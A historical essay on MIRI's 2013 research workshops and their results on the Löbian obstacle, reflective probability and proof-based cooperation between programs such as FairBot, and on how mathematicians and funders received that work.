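| Dates | Place | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Probability and self-reference ("Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic") |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Several problems at once, including "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" |
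| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | How to give probabilities to mathematical statements |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | The same subject, with seven short technical reports |

The institute had planned for later workshops to have four to eight people and cost about $5,000 each, less than the $5,960 it had once budgeted for a single paper on anthropics. Most were larger than planned. The institute kept the April workshop broad because it wanted to find out which problems were tractable and who could make progress on them. MIRI (2013) had announced it in two parts, with eight newcomers joining the original four for the first nine days. Only five people stayed for all three weeks.

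According to Muehlhauser's *2013 in Review* for MIRI, 35 researchers came to the five workshops that year. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics. In 2011 nobody on the institute's own staff had a PhD, so this was a real change in who was doing the work. But only three of the 35 were assistant professors or higher, and Muehlhauser noted that nearly all the participants were under 30 and had published little. He wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and be better at writing papers for peer review.

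The institute also used the workshops to recruit. Between June and December, 227 people sent serious applications. The institute considered 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 were people it had hardly known before. One of the year's newcomers was Nate Soares, a programmer at Google. He worked through several textbooks from the institute's list of recommended courses, attended the December workshop, and became the institute's executive director in 2015. At the end of 2013, the institute still had only one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, and four people to run the organisation.

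Some of the results were negative. In July the participants studied a program that learns mathematical generalisations by checking cases, as a scientist might. As it checks more numbers and finds that they have some property, it gives a higher probability to the claim that every number has it. They proved that such a program can end up giving a probability of zero to true statements of the slightly more complicated form "for every number there is another number such that…". In December they found a fault in a method proposed by Abram Demski, who had attended in July. Given evidence that nine in ten numbers in some range have a property, a reasonable program should give a probability of about 90% that the next unchecked number has it. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Demski's method gave about 50%.

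Because results had been slow to reach readers, participants at the December workshop wrote theirs up on the spot, in rough form. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the output. The institute was still cautious about publishing. A July workshop participant said on LessWrong that Yudkowsky wanted people to be careful about discussing it, and the explanation given was that the institute needed to debate whether to publish one of the results. It had held the same debate about its first result, on probabilistic logic, and had published it.

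Muehlhauser felt that the institute had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years together. By his account, the earlier work consisted of some non-technical papers such as CEV, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers by de Blanc and Dewey. For 2013 he listed five papers and the seven reports. The comparison is fair if it measures how much a mathematician could read and check. However, none of the twelve items had completed peer review at a journal by the end of the year, so the new programme had not yet produced anything that counted by the measure critics had used in 2011.

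He added that, if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than all the 2013 workshops had. Outsiders could not check this, and similar claims had annoyed them before.

### Why a machine can't simply trust itself

Much of this mathematics started from the institute's old problem of how a seed AI could keep its goals while rewriting its own code. Before an AI replaces itself with a successor, it can't check every action the successor will take, because a successor is useful only if it can handle situations its predecessor didn't anticipate. The aim is therefore for the AI to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

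A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. Let $S$ be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for proving things, strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $S$ contains a proof of $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } S \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". If the system can prove that a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true, then it can already prove $\varphi$. That sounds harmless until $\varphi$ is something false, such as $0=1$. A system that could prove "if I ever prove that $0=1$, then $0=1$" would go on to prove that $0=1$. So no consistent system can prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy.

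An AI that reasons in $S$ therefore can't prove that a successor reasoning in $S$ is reliable. It can prove this only for a successor that uses a weaker system, and that successor can do so only for one that uses a still weaker system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a June 2013 paper, which took about two months of researchers' time to write. One of the December reports, Benja Fallenstein's "An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent", describes a partial remedy. It allows an endless sequence of successors, although each still uses a weaker system than the one before.

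It is also dangerous for an AI to trust its later versions too much. In "The Procrastination Paradox", another of the December reports, Yudkowsky considered an AI that has to press a button at some point. If each version can prove that the next will make sure the button gets pressed, no version ever presses it.

### A probability that describes itself

The first workshop approached the obstacle through a result about truth that Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. He showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the language's true sentences. If it did, one could write a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$G$ is not true", and $G$ would be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction.

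Logicians usually avoid paradoxes about truth in one of two ways. They can discuss the truth of sentences in one language using a second, richer language, whose own sentences need a third, and so on. Or they can allow some sentences to be neither true nor false. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains that the second approach leaves a great many useful sentences undefined along with the paradoxes, and that the language cannot express which ones are undefined.

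Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz replaced truth with probability. They considered functions $P$ that give every sentence a probability in a coherent way. This means that one can imagine a weighted collection of possible worlds in which $P(\varphi)$ is the total weight of the worlds where $\varphi$ holds. Contradictions get 0 and logical truths get 1. They then added a symbol for $P$ to the language, so that sentences could discuss their own probabilities, and asked that $P$ should be right about itself. Their reflection principle says that for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

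$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Longrightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

The corner marks show that the inner $P$ is a symbol inside a sentence, applied to the code number of $\varphi$. In words, if the probability of $\varphi$ lies between $a$ and $b$, then $P$ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

The result depends on the implication running in only one direction. Suppose it ran in both, and take a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "$P(G) < 1$". Then $P(G)$ would be below 1 exactly when $P$ assigned probability 1 to "$P(G) < 1$". Since that statement is equivalent to $G$, $P(G)$ would be below 1 exactly when it equaled 1, which brings back the contradiction in the liar's paradox.

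With the weaker principle, a sentence of this kind gets a definite value. Let $G$ be equivalent to "$P(G) < 0.5$".

- Suppose $P(G)$ were above 0.5. By the reflection principle, $P$ would be certain that $P(G)$ is above 0.5. It would then be certain that $G$ is false, so $P(G)$ would be 0, which is not above 0.5.
- Suppose $P(G)$ were below 0.5. Then $P$ would be certain that $P(G)$ is below 0.5, which is what $G$ says. So $P(G)$ would be 1, which is not below 0.5.

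The only value left is exactly 0.5, which causes no contradiction. Under the principle, $P$ is certain that $P(G)$ lies within any band around 0.5, however narrow, but never that it equals 0.5. $P$ is half sure that the value is very slightly below 0.5, which is what $G$ states. An outside mathematician can see that the value is exactly 0.5, but $P$ cannot. The draft describes this as overcoming the liar paradox "by tolerating an infinitesimal error".

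Soares sketches the proof that some $P$ obeys the principle for all sentences at once in *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, which he wrote just before attending his first workshop. He starts with the set of all coherent probability functions that are certain of the axioms. He then matches each function $P'$ in the set with the group of functions that are certain of every true statement about the values $P'$ gives. The functions in this group therefore describe $P'$ correctly. A fixed-point theorem due to Shizuo Kakutani, of a kind that economists use to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees that at least one function belongs to its own group and so describes itself correctly.

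Soares admitted that he didn't yet understand Kakutani's theorem, which shows how much some of the newcomers were learning as they went. The theorem proves only that such a $P$ exists and gives no way to compute one, so nobody could build an AI that used it. $P$ also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the reflection principle, because that again leads to a contradiction. The four had set out to find a way round the Löbian obstacle, and Yudkowsky was clear that they hadn't yet shown that this was one. By June 2014 Christiano had a different approach. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes a practical algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, which he got by dropping the requirement that the probabilities be fully consistent.

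### Programs that cooperate by proof

The April workshop's main result used Löb's theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of 2.

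*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers players that are computer programs and can read each other's source code before they choose. Economists had studied this since the 1980s and knew one way for such programs to cooperate. A program of this kind, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It never cooperates with a defector, but it is very fragile. Adding a comment to the code of one copy is enough to make the two defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out about a program of this type.

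A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

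The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so it seems equally possible that both cooperate or that both defect. Let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second does. The proof takes four steps.

1. From the way the programs work, arithmetic proves $\Box A \rightarrow B$ and $\Box B \rightarrow A$. If there is a proof that the first cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate, and the other way round.
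2. Together these give $(\Box A \land \Box B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each, so arithmetic also proves $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$.
4. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "$A$ and $B$" in place of $\varphi$. So arithmetic proves $A \land B$, and both programs cooperate.

The tie between cooperating and defecting breaks because both programs search for a proof of cooperation and defect only if they find none. The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, within limits.

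Barasz and colleagues see one fault in FairBot, which is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone and that FairBot could safely exploit. They defend this harsh judgement with a comic example in which you have a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital but didn't, so by their payoffs you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that has cooperated, yet nobody thinks you owe it anything in return.

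PrudentBot corrects the fault by adding a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The second proof uses ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. The extra axiom is needed when the opponent is FairBot, for example, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Ordinary arithmetic can't rule out such a proof without proving its own consistency, which it can't do.

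The table shows what each program does when it meets the others.

| Program | An exact copy | A rewritten copy | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, and there may be no useful sense in which any program is. Somebody can always write an opponent that punishes PrudentBot specifically. FairBot also has a series of slower and slower variants, and every program in PrudentBot's family that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with the variants far enough along the series.

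Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." The theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical. Real agents can't give each other reliable copies of their source code, and the proof searches could take impossibly long.

Part of the result predated the workshop. Vladimir Slepnev, the research associate, had proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues credit him. PrudentBot and the general theory were new, and two of the authors wrote a program that checked the results. The paper also addressed a complaint from 2011. The institute's ideas about decision theory had existed for years in blog posts and a report that few specialists would read. The paper presented one of these ideas as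 a theorem and cited the economists who had worked on the same problem since the 1960s.

It also led to later papers. Andrew Critch, who attended the April and July workshops, wrote the 2016 paper on programs with limited computing time, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published his work on the subject in 2019. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites that article and notes that a version of "Robust Cooperation" had appeared at a workshop of a major AI conference in 2014. "Definability of Truth" was less successful. Philosophers working on self-referential probability cited it, but the institute still describes it as a draft in its own list of workshops.

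### What mathematicians made of it

John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, discussed the first result more publicly than any other outsider. He had a large online following for his explanations of mathematics. Within days of the draft's release in March 2013, he posted about it on Google+ and then wrote a longer article on his blog. He discussed details such as whether one of the paper's three axioms for probability was necessary. In December he attended a workshop and wrote about that too.

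Baez and Gowers were outside the institute and had no reason to be polite about a bad paper, so their attention is decent evidence that the mathematics was worth reading. One LessWrong reader said it considerably raised their confidence that people at the institute could produce original and solid results. The reader's confidence that the institute would succeed in its mission also rose, but only to "still pretty low". Another, who admitted they had never expected anything scientifically noteworthy from the institute, was impressed by the mathematics but said it wasn't obvious that the work had anything to do with AI safety.

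Readers also did some of a referee's work. One pointed out that the main theorem looked trivial as stated in the draft. Fallenstein traced this to a missing prime symbol, which made the theorem cover the original language instead of the extended one. The proof already established the stronger statement, and Christiano corrected the draft. Months later, readers of Soares's walkthrough found that the axioms as written didn't guarantee that "$p$ and $q$" has the same probability as "$q$ and $p$". Swapping two terms in one axiom fixed this. These exchanges were much closer to the Polymath Project than the earlier LessWrong discussions of decision theory were, because everybody agreed on what would count as a mistake.

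Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote a paper responding to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on the Löbian obstacle. He presented it at the December workshop, and Fallenstein replied. Muehlhauser had said in March 2011 that if the institute wrote for academics, critics would respond and some of what they wrote would be right. The technical work had not drawn that kind of response until Weaver's paper.

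Muehlhauser reported that the main complaint from the researchers the institute most wanted to work with was that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to make. He also found that every open problem Yudkowsky had described had earlier academic work related to it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, for instance, had been writing since 2003 about programs that rewrite themselves only when they can prove that the change is an improvement. Muehlhauser took this overlap as an encouraging sign that Friendly AI could fit into ordinary academic fields. Critics had pointed to the same overlap in 2012, when they told Yudkowsky to search the literature first.

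In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and should now expand. Academics who found the problem important were asking him what the technical agenda was and what their students could do about it, which few of them had asked about CEV.

### The review of 2016

The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy in 2016. While considering a grant to the institute, it asked academics and its own technical advisers to read a selection of the institute's papers, which the institute chose, at least at first. In *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, Soares writes that the institute sent Nick Beckstead, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, what it considered its four most important results of 2015.

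Nobody reviewed the papers of 2013, so reviews of other papers are indirect evidence about the workshops. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" is fairly closely linked to them. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who wrote it, had both been at the Oxford workshop, and it continues the work on the Löbian obstacle in real proof-checking software. The reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews* found its logical foundations standard for the field, but warned that the approach might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. Fallenstein and Kumar had introduced the work with programs that update themselves, but hadn't tried it on one. The reviewer left open whether this was a flaw or simply the next thing to do.

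Open Philanthropy was more critical of the work as a whole, judging the reviewed output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also doubted that the research agenda would do much to make AI safer. It still gave the institute $500,000, partly to support an organisation that had drawn attention to the problem early. Soares called the write-up "definitely quite critical, and not an endorsement".

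The comparison with a graduate student is harsh for an organisation with several researchers, but it also implies that the institute was doing research of a kind universities recognise, which critics in 2011 had doubted. Open Philanthropy's opinion later improved. In 2017 it gave the institute $3.75 million over three years, citing, among other reasons, a leading machine learning researcher's very favourable review of the institute's 2016 paper "Logical Induction". The paper gives an algorithm, though one far too slow for practical use, for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The July 2013 workshop had been about the same problem.

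### Whether the theorems apply to real AI

Mathematics can be sound and still not apply to real AI systems. FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for proofs in arithmetic. The AI systems that companies went on to build are neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data and don't choose their actions by proving theorems. Nobody can tell what such a network will do by reading its code, because what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers. If the Löbian obstacle arises only for machines that rely solely on proofs, it may never affect a machine that anyone builds.

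The institute's researchers knew this objection and partly accepted it, agreeing that a real machine would have to use probabilities. But they said nobody understood how to reason probabilistically about logic, so they worked on that while also studying self-reference in ordinary logic, which people understood well. They admitted that the problems might disappear once probabilities were introduced, but saw no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely. If the problems remained, the researchers expected at least some of the insights to be useful.

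Muehlhauser's reply was more practical. He doubted that the institute would build most of a Friendly AI itself. He wanted humanity to have as much safety research as possible available when AGI was near, and he asked a sceptic whether they wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort to one with 40. He also thought technical problems would attract the most gifted young people better than forecasting or philosophy would.

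His point about recruitment has held up best. Christiano later led research at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback, and Jan Leike, who came to the Oxford workshop as a student, became one of the heads of OpenAI's alignment team. Neither used FairBot in that work. The argument from the 120 points is weaker, because it holds only if effort on the theorems contributes to the safety of the AI that people actually build, which is the point in dispute.

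Muehlhauser had noticed a related difficulty in 2013. He wrote that people could work all day on mathematics very close to the institute's interests and produce nothing of value for Friendly AI, unless they thought about the problem from that point of view. This is in some tension with the strategy of April 2013, in which mathematics appealed partly because people could work on it without sharing the institute's concerns.

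The institute eventually stopped treating technical research as its main hope. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it no longer expected alignment research, its own or anyone else's, to succeed in time. One reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* had hoped for this for a while and admired the humility it must have taken, but wondered whether staff hired for technical knowledge could do work that needed quite different skills. The researchers who had carried on the mathematical programme left later that year to continue it independently. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compared the field's understanding of how to make AI safe to alchemy and called for an international halt to developing more powerful systems.

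The institute had turned to mathematics to have the theory ready ahead of advances in AI. By its own account this failed, because AI advanced much faster than the theory. It did not conclude that the theorems of 2013 were wrong or useless.

### The textbook

In 2011, quartz allowed 15 years for a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI. No such textbook had appeared when that period ended in November 2026.

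Textbooks exist on related subjects. In 2024, Dan Hendrycks published a general introduction to AI safety, and Marcus Hutter and two co-authors published a textbook on the mathematical theory of ideal intelligent agents, with a chapter on safety. The institute's closest attempt at a textbook was "Embedded Agency" (2018), in which Demski and Scott Garrabrant explained how the problems from the workshops fit together. It is a clear guide, but most of the questions it covers are still open, and the kind of textbook quartz had in mind consists mainly of answers.

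A few of the questions have been answered, and the theory of programs that read each other's code is probably the most nearly complete. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025) still used FairBot as its worked example and, in an appendix, derived cooperation from Löb's theorem much as Slepnev's proof did.
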